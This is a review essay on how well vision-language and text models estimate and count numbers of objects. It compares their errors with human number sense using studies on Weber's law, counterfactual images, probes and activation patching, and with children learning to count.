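Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, showed models pictures of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots or clip-art shapes, with 50 pictures for each number and kind of object. They also asked image generators to draw a given number of objects. For each model and kind of object, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the spread and the mean of the answers:

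log(spread) = α + β · log(mean)

Scalar variability corresponds to a slope β of 1. With a slope of 0.7, doubling the number would increase the spread by only about 60%.

GPT-4V's slopes for people (0.98), butterflies (1.07) and clip-art (1.23) did not differ significantly from 1, but its slope for dots (0.73) did. The spread of Gemini's answers was regularly related to the number only in pictures of people, where the slope was 0.62. The image generator DALL-E 3 came closest to the human pattern, with slopes between 0.85 and 1.10 for all four kinds of object it drew.

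These slopes are based on very few points. Testolin and colleagues left out small numbers on which a model made no errors, so a model that was exact up to four had only six numbers left. With six points, a test can detect a difference from 1 only if the slope is well away from it. An older model, ViLT, also had slopes close to 1 when counting people and butterflies, although it was right only 28% of the time and often miscounted one or two objects. A slope of 1 is therefore poor evidence of a number sense by itself.

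ViLT's errors also depended heavily on what it was counting. People estimate apples much as they estimate butterflies, so their patterns of answers should be similar for both. The lowest correlation between a model's answer patterns for any two kinds of object was 0.04 for ViLT, 0.27 for BLIP-2 (another older model), 0.70 for Gemini and 0.87 for GPT-4V.

*Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025), the published version of the study, added newer models and a different test, which compared each model's answers with those of an ideal human observer who makes no errors up to four and estimates larger numbers with 15% noise. The correlations were 0.93 for Gemini, 0.92 for GPT-4V, and 0.89 and 0.90 for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

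Those figures are weaker evidence of a close match than they seem, because a perfect counter would score about 0.8 on the same measure. It would agree completely with the ideal observer up to four, and would give the observer's most common answer for every larger number. Only the part of a correlation above 0.8 can reflect human-like errors. ViLT (0.67) and BLIP-2 (0.52) scored below 0.8.

### What 84% means with twelve options

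Ten objects is a small range for testing Weber's law. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used up to 100 objects. They tested seven open models on 10,800 generated pictures of apples, butterflies and human figures under six visual conditions. Accuracy ranged from 15.6% for InternVL3-1B to 84.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The models had to choose among twelve options: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. A model shown 46 objects that estimated 52 would still choose correctly, so the 84% accuracy does not measure exact counting. Fu and colleagues also asked the models to answer without options, but did not report accuracy for those answers because some responses broke off before giving a number.

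The wide spacing of the options does make the test useful for checking Weber's law. Above five, most options are about one and a half times the one before, so an estimator whose noise is a constant percentage of the set size should do about equally well with medium and large sets. The last column of the table gives the expected score of such an estimator, assuming it is exact up to four, has 15% noise above that and picks the nearest option.

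| Objects shown | Four most accurate models | Estimator with 15% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 95% | 100% |
| 5, 7, 11, 18 | 86% | 80% |
| 29, 46, 74, 100 | 52% | 83% |
| All twelve | 78% | 88% |

An estimator that could not count past four would thus beat the best model overall. The models did slightly better than this estimator on medium sets and much worse on large ones. Their average error rose from about 4% of the true number to 17%, whereas Weber's law predicts a roughly constant percentage. Either the spread of their answers grew faster than the number itself, or their answers for large sets were biased in one direction.

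### Undercounting

Fu and colleagues found that all seven models gave answers that were too low, on average, for sets of more than 50 objects. But the only sets that large had 74 or 100 objects, and no answer option was higher than 100, so any wrong answer about a picture of 100 objects had to be too low.

Free answers are better evidence. Jia and colleagues found that the two strongest Gemini models undercounted dots when there were more than the models could count exactly. Other models do not all err in the same direction. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL tends to undercount and Kimi-VL to overcount. Testolin and colleagues found that, in the pictures of up to ten objects, Gemini's answers were too low for four kinds of object and too high for clip-art. LLaVA, an open model, overcounted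 people and undercounted butterflies.

People also underestimate in some contexts and overestimate in others (van den Berg, Lindskog and colleagues, 2017). A reversal between pictures of people and pictures of butterflies is harder to reconcile with a general sense of number, because both sets had the same layout and range. Undercounting can also occur without estimation, since anyone who counts one by one and misses a few items will get too low a total.

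### Round numbers

People round when they give an estimate as a number. *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* describes experiments in which some participants typed their estimates and others marked them on a scale. The typed answers clustered on round numbers, but the marks did not. The rounding therefore seems to come from producing a number rather than perceiving the quantity.

Models learn from text in which round numbers are unusually common. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* describes how a number's size and roundness influence how often people use it. Testolin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the captions of two collections of training images, one with about 3 million pictures and the other with 400 million. They searched for numbers attached to countable things, as in "3 tall trees", and excluded measurements and product names.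 Larger numbers were much rarer than small ones, but the decline was less steep for multiples of ten.

This supports the idea that models get more practice with small numbers, at least in captions. It is weaker evidence about the pictures, because when the researchers checked a few image-caption pairs by hand, the number in the caption sometimes had nothing to do with the number of objects shown.

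Models favour certain answers, but these are not always round numbers. ViLT and BLIP-2 favoured numbers such as 4 and 6, and the three weakest models in the test with twelve options kept repeating a few of the options whatever the picture contained. *CountVideoBench* cites earlier work that found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and whose vision encoder is used in many other models. This differs from human rounding, because a person who answers 25 for 27 dots has estimated the number and then simplified it, while a model that answers 4 or 6 to everything may not have estimated at all.

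The errors that look most human come from informal tests. *How AI Counts Things*, a post on the blog synthsentience, reports that Grok's most common answer was 25 for every true number from 25 to 35. Gemini's and Llama's answers also jumped between certain numbers, but in smaller steps. With reasoning switched on, Grok's answers began to follow the true number, and GPT-5.5 was right on every trial. These results are only suggestive, but a controlled version would be easy to run. If a model's answers no longer clustered at 25 when it marked its estimate on a scale, it would be rounding at the same stage as people do.

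### Size, density and area

Ten apples usually cover more of a picture than five and often sit closer together, so a viewer could judge number from area or density without separating the items. Psychologists disagree about how much people rely on these cues. In a 2025 paper, Negen contrasts two accounts of human vision. In the first, the visual system separates the items and estimates their number directly, alongside their area. In the second, it estimates density first. Even the first account does not claim that people can ignore area completely when choosing between two sets.

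Human estimates also depend on visual coherence, roughly how alike the items are. Qu, Sheng and colleagues describe earlier findings that more coherent sets seem more numerous, and that this illusion grows stronger as children develop (*Untangling the Visual Coherence Effect of Numerosity Perception Throughout Development*).

Fu and colleagues tested whether models rely on total area to judge number. In their basic pictures, every object was 50 by 50 pixels, so total area rose with number. In another condition, they kept total area the same, so objects shrank as their number grew. Models that relied on total area should do worse without that cue, but accuracy rose slightly for the four better models, from 77.8% to 79.1%, and from 20.2% to 32.2% for the three weaker ones.

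Fixing the total area also made most of the objects bigger, which may have made them easier for the weaker models to detect. That could explain why the result seems to count against a human-like area effect. The fixed area equalled that of 100 basic objects, so every set of fewer than 100 had larger objects than before. A single apple was 500 pixels wide instead of 50. CLIP reduces each picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224, which leaves a basic object about 11 pixels wide, a third of the width of one of CLIP's patches.

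Object size also perfectly predicted number, because one object was always twice as wide as each object in a set of four. A better test would vary size independently of number and check whether the answers shift up or down. Accuracy alone cannot show such a shift, because a bias can correct some errors while causing others.

Density had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers confined the objects to a region with a roughly constant outer boundary, so that larger sets were more crowded, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both groups of models. The objects' appearance mattered more. The better models' accuracy fell to 72.1% when plain silhouettes replaced the detailed objects, but was 77.7% with coloured dots and 80.9% with grey ones.

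The kind of object explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, and the choice of model explained far more than any visual condition. The strong effect of object kind in ViLT and BLIP-2 may therefore be partly a weakness of older models. But the two studies measured different things, since a model can be equally accurate with people and butterflies while overestimating one and underestimating the other.

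### Do vision encoders respond to number itself?

Testing vision encoders is a more direct way to separate number from area. In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?*, Rivière, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared encoders trained on images alone with CLIP encoders trained on images and captions. They showed each encoder pairs of pictures with white dots or rectangles and measured how similar its vectors for the two pictures were.

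Pairs with the same number of items produced more similar vectors than pairs with different numbers, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in total area. The effect was small. Similarity fell by about 0.002 for each additional item of difference, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. Area also had its own effect. Both types of encoder became more sensitive to number in later layers.

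The encoders trained with captions were slightly more sensitive to number than the others. Language may have helped them, as number words seem to help people, but they had also learned from about 2 billion image–text pairs, compared with 14 million images for the others. Rivière and colleagues argue that the extra data should also have increased sensitivity to area, but it did not. This makes the language explanation more plausible, but settling the question would require comparing encoders trained on the same pictures with and without captions.

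Using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, Fu and colleagues could recover the number of dots from early layers of the vision encoder in both strong and weak models. The weaker models lost much of this information later, in the language part, before they answered.

However, the researchers trained the probes on pictures with dots of a fixed size, so the dots' total area was exactly proportional to their number. A probe could therefore have succeeded by detecting total area instead of number. The result would be more convincing if the same probes also worked on the pictures with constant total area.

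### How people arrive at an estimate

Inferring a human-like number sense from a model's human-like errors requires knowing what produces those errors in people, and new evidence complicates the standard explanation. Solstad, Kaspersen and Romijn (2026) showed people dot patterns for 100 milliseconds, then a mask to interrupt further viewing. Researchers have generally assumed that such a brief display leaves no time for deliberate strategies.

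In interviews, participants said they compared the dot pattern with earlier ones, split it into groups that they added or multiplied, or counted dots from a brief visual memory. Surveys linked these reports to the participants' answers and response times. In preregistered experiments, comparing the dots with labelled examples changed the estimates and their spread, and counting from memory extended the range in which people were exact. Splitting the dots into groups produced a bias involving prime numbers, presumably because multiplying equal groups never gives a prime.

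The preprint *Comparative judgements and higher cognitive processes in human numerosity estimation* argues that exactness on small sets, underestimation of large ones and scalar variability may all come partly from general cognitive processes. The published abstract is more cautious and suggests combining these processes with existing accounts of perception. Researchers have also re-examined scalar variability itself. For example, Testolin and McClelland (2021) revisited two case studies in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*

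If strategies shape people's errors, a model could make similar errors by using a similar strategy, without having an approximate number system. In one of the blog's examples, Grok divided a picture of 26 dots into five regions and counted 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3. It added these correctly to get 23, but it had already missed three dots. When the experimenters coloured the dots in groups, Grok gave the right total. A person might well make the same mistake, but we can learn little from it about how either of them perceives a quantity at a glance.

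### Are numbers spaced logarithmically inside text models?

Text-only language models also represent numbers internally, and researchers can compare these representations with the human mental scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, mainly studied two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli gave each model 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, placing each number in five different sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity". Averaging the internal vectors over the five sentences gave one vector for each number, and comparing every pair of numbers gave 325 distances.

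A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than an evenly spaced one in all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli examined. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the evenly spaced scale.

Fu and colleagues found similar compression in the language parts of their four better vision-language models. The weaker models had less orderly scales, but most were also older or smaller, so this does not show that the disorder caused their counting errors.

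Models with compressed distances between numbers did not always compare them as people do. Llama was asked to choose the larger of two quantities written differently, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Its accuracy rose from 75% when the larger was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times as great. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range, although the interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's choices depended more on the absolute difference. Mistral scored 50% even with pairs of ordinary digits, because it chose by the answer's position.

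Cacioli then altered the models' activations along the direction that encoded number. In Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by about 3 percentage points in an early layer, four times the effect of a random change. In the later layer where the spacing was most regular, the effect was close to that of a random change. Llama may therefore rely little on this logarithmic spacing when it compares numbers, although the test would miss a comparison that used several directions.

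### Does variability fall as numbers get larger?

Human estimates follow a pattern of noise as well as spacing. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, reused the data from the first study to measure how much the vectors for a number varied across the five sentences. The analysis fitted the relation

variability ∝ *n*^α

and took α = 1 as the prediction of scalar variability. Along the main axis that separated the numbers, α was −0.19 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, −0.21 for Mistral and −0.09 for the base version of Llama. An exponent of −0.19 means that variability falls by more than half between 10 and 1,000, whereas an exponent of 1 would make it a hundred times greater.

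Cacioli concludes that the models share the spacing of biological number representations but have the opposite pattern of noise. The contrast is probably smaller, because the predicted exponent of +1 applies to an evenly spaced scale. On a logarithmic scale, scalar variability means constant noise, or an exponent of 0. Converted back to ordinary numbers, variability with an exponent of −0.19 would grow as *n*^0.81, only a little more slowly than the number itself. Across all dimensions, after correction for general differences between sentences, the exponents were between −0.005 and −0.009, so the noise was almost constant.

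This variation may also not be noise. A person may give different estimates of the same picture, but a model given the same sentence twice produces essentially the same internal vector, so variation across five sentences mainly reflects context. Numbers that are more common in text varied more, with a correlation of about 0.84, and Cacioli suggests this is because they occur in a wider variety of phrases. The models also had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and processed no images, so the findings may not apply to larger models or to the way a vision-language model represents a set of dots.

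### Familiar objects

Models can miscount even a small set when a familiar thing has been altered. When a picture shows a dog with five legs, for example, a model often answers four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered animals, logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things, and asked five leading models of 2025 to count the changed feature. The models had been right about every original image the researchers checked. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what would normally be true.

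The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would give 50%. Without these, the models averaged about 11% on the six counting tasks. For animals with an extra leg, they were right only 2% of the time. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the full benchmark, so some questions were difficult for them too.

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38%, so the scene had caused some of the errors by biasing the models toward a particular answer. But some of the altered features, such as the stripes on a flag, were small or crowded, which could also have caused errors.

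Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, reduced that difficulty by using mostly small numbers and making sure the altered parts were fully visible. They tested 16 models, including some from 2026, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number.

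People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These scores use the majority vote of 25 people for each image, which hides individual mistakes, but they show that the changes were easy to see. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 47.5% on the altered images, although its estimated range for counting plain dots exactly was 20. A model's counting range with dots is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice a fifth leg.

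The models were worse at noticing a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, but only 22% to 36% of the time when there was an extra one. A model that recognises a horse and assumes it has four legs would produce this difference, because a missing leg leaves nothing in the picture to contradict the assumption. Noisy estimation would not obviously do so.

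Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were mainly reacting to what they recognised in the picture. Warning them that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and turning on reasoning in four of the models raised it by 3.8. In the earlier study, Vo and colleagues used linear probes to recover the number of legs from vision encoders' output with 95% accuracy, so the output usually contained information about the extra leg even when the model's answer left it out.

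## Where inside a model is the count lost?

A model that answers "four" for a dog with five legs could have gone wrong at any of three stages, which Pang, Hou and colleagues name in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. It may not have separated the fifth leg from the others (visual individuation). It may have separated all five legs but not combined them into a total (magnitude awareness). Or its internal vectors may have contained the right total, but it still produced the wrong number word (symbolic mapping).

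The interference and serial-processing accounts both locate the failure early in the model, where it has to keep objects apart. Pang and colleagues locate it at the very end. If they are right, a small repair near the model's output should greatly improve its counting, but no later repair can recover objects that the model never separated.

### Counting text to 99 and images to 49

Pang and colleagues trained a very small vision-language model from scratch, so they knew which numbers appeared in its training data in each format. Its images were 19-by-19 Go boards, on which it had to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. The numbers of black and white stones differed by up to 30, so the model could not reliably infer the answer from how full the board was. Each stone filled exactly one image patch, so a board became 361 tokens and no two stones shared a token.

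The language part first learned to count a target letter that appeared up to 99 times in strings of 361 characters. The whole model then learned to count up to 49 stones on a board, while its training on text still included counts up to 99. Boards with 50 to 99 stones therefore tested whether the model could connect a new visual quantity with a number it already used for text.

The model counted perfectly up to 99 letters and up to 49 stones, but scored 0% on boards with 50 to 99 stones. Its text counting also collapsed at 100 letters, so it had not learned a general rule for counting even in text.

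To test whether the vision encoder had lost information about the stones, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether a board position held a black stone, using only the vector for that position. They trained it only on boards with up to 49 stones, then applied it to all 361 positions of fuller boards and added up the detections. The sum matched the true number on boards with as many as 120 stones.

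They also checked that the model used these vectors. When they hid the tokens of one to four stones, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number hidden. With five hidden, it did so about three-quarters of the time. They ran this check only on boards with up to 49 stones, which the model could already count, so it doesn't show how the model processed fuller boards.

### The probe finds stones, not a total

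The probe is good evidence that the small model kept the stones apart. It is not evidence that the model computed how many there were, because the experimenters did the adding:

detected total = *f*(*z*₁) + *f*(*z*₂) + … + *f*(*z*₃₆₁)

Here *zᵢ* is the vector for position *i*, and *f* is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 otherwise. Every stone fills one patch and black differs from white, so a probe applied to the raw pixels could probably reach the same total, but that would not show that the pixels contain the number 75.

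Pang and colleagues also probed every layer of the small model and got 100% accuracy at each one. They conclude that the exact number survives up to the output. But the layers could be passing along which positions hold stones without any layer combining them into a count.

The comparison task comes closer to testing for a total. The task was to determine whether a board and a string of letters contained the same number of targets. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50%. For this task, the model had trained only on boards of up to 49 stones, yet it was right more than 70% of the time on boards of 50 to 99. Its accuracy began to fall around the middle of that range and reached chance above 99 stones.

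To do this, the model must have combined information from many positions, so it probably had some overall measure of quantity. That measure could have been a rough estimate, which is enough to tell 75 stones from 40 letters. It could also have been the proportion of black stones instead of their number, since every board has 361 points and the counting strings had 361 characters. Even exact matching does not always require a total, as the Pirahã speakers showed when they laid out one balloon for each spool.

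The comparison task suggests that the model still represents an approximate quantity for numbers beyond those it had seen in images. It does not suggest that the model had an exact count of 75 but failed to name it. Pairs that differ by a single item, with strings of varying length, would be a better test of whether it had an exact count.

### Answers of 49, 5 and 6

On the fuller boards, the small model mostly answered 49, 5 or 6, or gave no answer. The largest number it had learned to give for an image was 49. If it had been estimating, its answers to a board with 75 stones should have clustered around 75. Pang and colleagues infer that it could not connect the new quantities to number words and fell back on memorised answers.

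The 5s and 6s may have a different explanation. The model writes each digit as a separate token, so "57" is a "5" followed by a "7". No answer in image training was higher than 49, so every answer that began with 5 or a higher digit had only one digit. Shown 57 stones, the model might correctly begin with "5" and then stop. If so, it would answer "5" mainly for boards with 50 to 59 stones and "6" for boards with 60 to 69, and it would have connected the new quantities to at least the right tens digit. But it would also answer "7", "8" and "9" for fuller boards, and Pang and colleagues do not list those among the common wrong answers, so this explanation probably accounts for only part of the pattern.

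Pang and colleagues' other argument concerns attention heads, the components of a model that move information between tokens. For each example, they removed heads one at a time to find the smallest set that preserved the correct answer. In 73.58% of 6,400 examples, the heads needed for counting stones and those needed for counting letters did not overlap. They take this as support for their fractured magnitude hypothesis, which holds that the model represents visual and textual quantity separately, with no single number space, and can link the two only for numbers it has trained on in both formats.

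That percentage is much less striking given how small the model was. Its language part had four heads, two in each of two layers. If each task depended on one head chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. We do not know how many heads each task usually needed, so we cannot tell whether 73.58% is more separation than chance would produce. Separate heads also would not prove separate codes, because two heads can read from and write to the same internal code.

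### Does a large model fail in the same way?

Pang and colleagues repeated much of the study with Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, on 6-by-6 boards with up to 20 black stones. The model could write out a short check, such as the count for each row, before it answered. Its accuracy stayed above 50% on text, but on boards it fell once there were more than five stones and was close to zero by 15. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes in the first 40 layers of the language part were more than 99% accurate, and those in roughly the last 20 were slightly worse.

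So a large model also distinguishes individual stones on boards it cannot count. Unlike the small model's wrong answers, though, its wrong answers were scattered widely around the true number, as rough estimates would be, instead of clustering at a few values. Qwen3-VL has almost certainly trained on many pictures of six to fifteen things, so a lack of examples is a less likely cause of its errors than of the small model's. The researchers did not give Qwen3-VL the comparison task, so the evidence that a large model forms a total has to come from other work.

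### Evidence of a total in larger models

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on the final token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. If a probe can decode the count from this one vector, that is better evidence that the model represents the total, because the experimenters don't have to add anything up. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on images of one to nine objects.

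All but the simplest type of probe scored above 80% on the true count, and scores for Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect. The weakest model, InternVL2-1B, gave the right answer for only 24% to 30% of the simple test images. Probes for the true count scored best in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, so the correct number often seems to be available before the model produces a wrong one.

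Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, found a similar gap in five models with images of one to nine coloured shapes. In LLaVA-OneVision, a linear classifier read the number almost perfectly from the last layer, but the model's own answers were about 30 percentage points less accurate.

Both studies have the same weakness as Fu and colleagues' probes, because total area rose with number in their simple images. Che, Xue and colleagues object in *Counting Circuits* that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on such images before the language model has processed them. A high score is therefore informative only if a probe on the raw image, or on an untrained network, does clearly worse.

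Activation patching avoids this difficulty. The experimenter copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. The answer can change only if the model uses the information in those vectors. Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of images with matching layouts but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one image from each pair while replacing some of the model's vectors with those from the other.

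In the first 15 or so layers, replacing the image tokens' vectors with those from the second image made the model answer with the second image's number. Between layers 15 and 22, this influence shifted from the image tokens to the last token of the prompt. The correct number became the model's leading candidate only in the last two layers. Of the model's 784 attention heads, just 43 had a clear effect on the answer. Some of them, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attended to the objects and produced number words, including the Chinese word for "three".

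These results show when the count moves from the image tokens to the answer, but not what the image tokens contain. To investigate this, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, copied the vector of a single item into a very simple prompt and asked the model how many items there were. When the item came from a list of repeated words, the model answered with that item's position, so the fourth "apple" produced "four". The pattern was similar but less precise for images. The third object produced "3" with a probability of 0.71, while the fourth produced "4" with a probability of 0.34 and "5" with 0.49.

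Hasani and colleagues also transplanted the last few items of one input into the start of another. Suppose the first input has five objects, the second has four, and the last two objects of the first replace the first two of the second. A model that keeps a running count would resume from five, count the remaining two and reach seven. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer always changes as predicted, the effect was at most 0.9 for lists of words. For images it was between 0.22 and 0.51, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to keep a running count of objects, but not a reliable one.

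Empty parts of an image can also contain information about the total. In the largest images, background patches gave the correct number with an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for patches with objects. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have spread part of the total across the image before the image reaches the language part. In the small Go model, by contrast, hiding a stone lowered the count by one, as if each stone contributed separately.

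### Does correcting the read-out improve counting?

If a model encodes the right number and the error arises only when it outputs the answer, changing the last step should be enough to correct it. Researchers have tried this, and have also intervened at earlier points.

| Study | What the researchers did | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alghisi and colleagues | Retrained only the output layer of five models | Up 17.1 points on simple images and 4.5 on photographs |
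| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Pushed InternVL2-1B's activations towards the correct number | From about 27% to 46% in the best case |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | Asked four models again when a probe predicted an error | Up 5.3 points on average |
| Che and colleagues | Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 simple images and sharpened its attention | From 59% to 64% on photographs |
| Hasani and colleagues | Drew lines that divided each image into four regions | From 10% to 50% with 10 to 20 objects |

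The most direct test is to retrain the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a probability for each token. Alghisi and colleagues retrained only this layer, so the gain must come from better use of information already in the final vector, and part of the fault therefore lies in the output layer.

Retraining the output layer raised average accuracy on simple images to 78%, still well below that of the probes, even though both are linear maps. The probes were trained and tested on the same kinds of shapes, whereas the output layer was trained on white shapes and coloured plus signs and then tested on other objects. If the final vector represented number in the same way for every kind of object, the training should have carried over better. When the researchers retrained the layer on photographs and tested it on different ones, average accuracy still reached only 62%.

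The steering experiment by El-Shangiti and colleagues is weaker evidence for a naming failure. They took the probe's direction for the correct number, subtracted its direction for the model's wrong answer, and added the result to the model's activations. Random directions did not help, so the probe's directions do influence the answer. But calculating the steering direction required knowing the correct number. Steering towards a wrong number might work just as well, in which case the experiment would not show that the model already represented the correct one.

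The results of asking the model again are also hard to interpret. The second prompt described the previous answer as "definitely wrong", so picking at random from the other eight numbers would correct 12.5% of errors. InternVL2-1B corrected 8% to 17% of the errors that the probe had flagged in the simple images. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, well above chance, but a model whose errors are mostly off by one could do this by switching to a neighbouring number. Using the probe to choose which images to ask about again did not always help. In 7 of 20 comparisons, asking again about every image worked better, and in one it worked equally well.

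Che and colleagues changed the attention components in every layer, so their improvement cannot be attributed specifically to the read-out. Part of their method rewarded the model for attending to the objects, which added 1.7 points on photographs beyond ordinary training with the same images. This small gain is consistent with some errors beginning when the model picks out the objects.

The best evidence against a fault confined to naming comes from Hasani and colleagues, who drew lines that divided the objects into four regions. The model was unchanged and still had to name numbers from 10 to 20, but it was right five times as often with the lines. It must therefore have been able to produce those number words once it had a usable total. Each region held about three to five objects, which is within the range that most models count well.

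Object size matters too. In the same paper's supplementary material, InternVL3.5's accuracy on one set of images rose from 46% to 74% when the shapes were four times as wide. The numbers to be named stayed the same, so the larger shapes must have helped at a stage before naming, probably by making the objects easier to detect.

### How intact is the count at the end?

All these studies find that a model's internal vectors often contain better information about number than its answers do, but they disagree about how precise that information remains for larger sets. Pang and colleagues argue that it stays exact until the last step. *Counting Circuits* reports that the clusters of internal states for larger numbers increasingly overlap, which would mean that the errors come from a loss of precision.

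Hasani and colleagues link the limit to the depth of the network. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they could decode small counts from early layers, but larger ones, up to nine, only from progressively deeper layers, roughly from the fifth to the sixteenth. A model with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few for larger counts. They found the same progression in a text-only model, so this explanation, unlike a missing link between vision and number words, also applies to text.

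Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They studied two language models with about 30 billion parameters each. A linear probe could recover the count even when the models answered wrongly, but near the output, the representations of neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those of neighbouring small ones. A probe trained only to separate numbers can learn a fine boundary between 14 and 15, whereas the model's output layer, which has to score every token in the vocabulary, may put that boundary in the wrong place.

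If images produce the same crowding, a probe could recover the count even when it is too imprecise for the model to name reliably. The overlap in *Counting Circuits* would then not contradict the high probe scores, especially since Che and colleagues flattened the internal states to two dimensions for display, which can make separate clusters appear to merge. Crowding would also explain why Qwen3-VL-32B's wrong answers scatter around the true number, but not why the small Go model so often answered 49.

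### Would more training data help?

Pang and colleagues conclude that more data will not be enough, and that models need a design or training method that forces them to use one number space for images and text. Their experiment shows only that a small model that never saw more than 49 stones did not extend its counting to 50 stones, even though it could count 50 letters. They did not test whether adding a few boards with more stones to the training data would change this.

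No training image had an answer above 49, so the model may also have learned a ceiling on its answers, on top of any missing link between the formats. Adding boards with 60 and 80 stones to the training set would help separate the two explanations. If the model then also counted boards with 67 and 74 stones correctly, a handful of examples would have been enough to connect the formats. If it learned only 60 and 80, the fractured magnitude hypothesis would look much stronger.

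More training data helps within the range it covers. Che and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 images of one to ten objects, and all three improved. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on photographs rose from 59% to 67%, although its developers had already included extra counting data. But a shortage of examples may not be the whole problem, even for small numbers. Hasani and colleagues report in their supplementary material that Qwen2.5-VL always counted lists of one to nine identical words correctly, but counted pictures of one to nine identical shapes correctly only 31% to 44% of the time.

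Models with much longer counting ranges, such as the two strongest Gemini models, seem to contradict the pessimistic conclusion, but it is unknown whether more data produced those ranges. Gemini 3.7 Flash also used many hidden tokens, which suggests that it may have tallied the dots in text instead of converting a visual quantity directly into a number word. The two Qwen3-VL models, which used no hidden tokens, had much shorter ranges.

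The long ranges therefore show that some vision-language models can count large sets, but they do not refute the fractured magnitude hypothesis. Refuting it would require a model with a known training set that gives exact answers, without intermediate text, for numbers that appeared in its training text but never in its training images.

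## Does counting item by item remove the limit?

Counting, which children take years to learn, lets people find the exact number of objects in a set too large to judge at a glance. A vision-language model could in principle do the same, marking one object after another and reading off the total. It would then not need a precise impression of a large set or a direct link from that impression to a number word. In practice, item-by-item counting helps some models a great deal and makes others worse.

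### How children learn to count exactly

Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, asked 73 children, aged from nearly three to just over four, to give a toy dinosaur a certain number of plastic lemons. Children at first understand only "one", then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". When asked for a larger number, they grab a handful. Often more than a year later, they start giving the right number for "five" and above, apparently all at once.

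A child can carry out the steps of counting before knowing what they are for. About half the children were still grabbing, although nearly all of these could recite the numbers to ten, and most could point once to each of ten pins in a row. When the experimenter counted the items in a hidden picture aloud and asked how many there were, these children usually repeated the last number. But when asked for five or six lemons, they counted aloud on only 11% of trials, compared with 67% for the more advanced children. Only the more advanced children did better than chance at saying whether a box of five things held six or seven after the experimenter added one or two.

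Pointing helps children carry out the steps of counting. In *The role of gesture in children's learning to count*, Graham watched 85 children aged two to four and found that they could match one gesture to each object before they could match one spoken word to each. In *The function of gesture in learning to count*, Alibali and DiRusso (1999) had 20 preschoolers count chips while pointing, while a puppet pointed for them, or while forbidden to point. The children counted more accurately with either kind of pointing. Those who pointed for themselves still sometimes lost track of which chips they had counted, while those with the puppet had trouble keeping the number words in step with the chips. Pointing for oneself therefore seems to help with both problems.

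Children can also move counted items aside, work row by row or split a large set into groups, but large or scattered sets are still difficult. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* reports that 81% of 644 children correctly counted eight rabbits in a row and 82% correctly counted six scattered sheep, but only 43% of those who tried to count twelve scattered pigs succeeded. When a sheet of paper hid the rabbits after the count, only 59% of the children could repeat their total.

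### Numbered tags on the image

Jia and colleagues gave nine models a way to mark objects while counting, much as a person might point with a finger. The model gives the coordinates of the objects it sees, and a simple program tags each point with a dot and a number. The program returns the tagged image with a prompt to check whether each tag is on a different object and whether any objects have no tag. The model can then add tags or answer, with at most six actions before it must give a total.

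The program does not recognise objects, so the model has to find them itself. But the program supplies the numbers in the right order, which removes the problem of matching number words to objects. In another condition, the model could zoom in, draw a grid or grey out objects it had counted, much as a child moves counted objects aside. These extra tools did not consistently improve results over tags alone.

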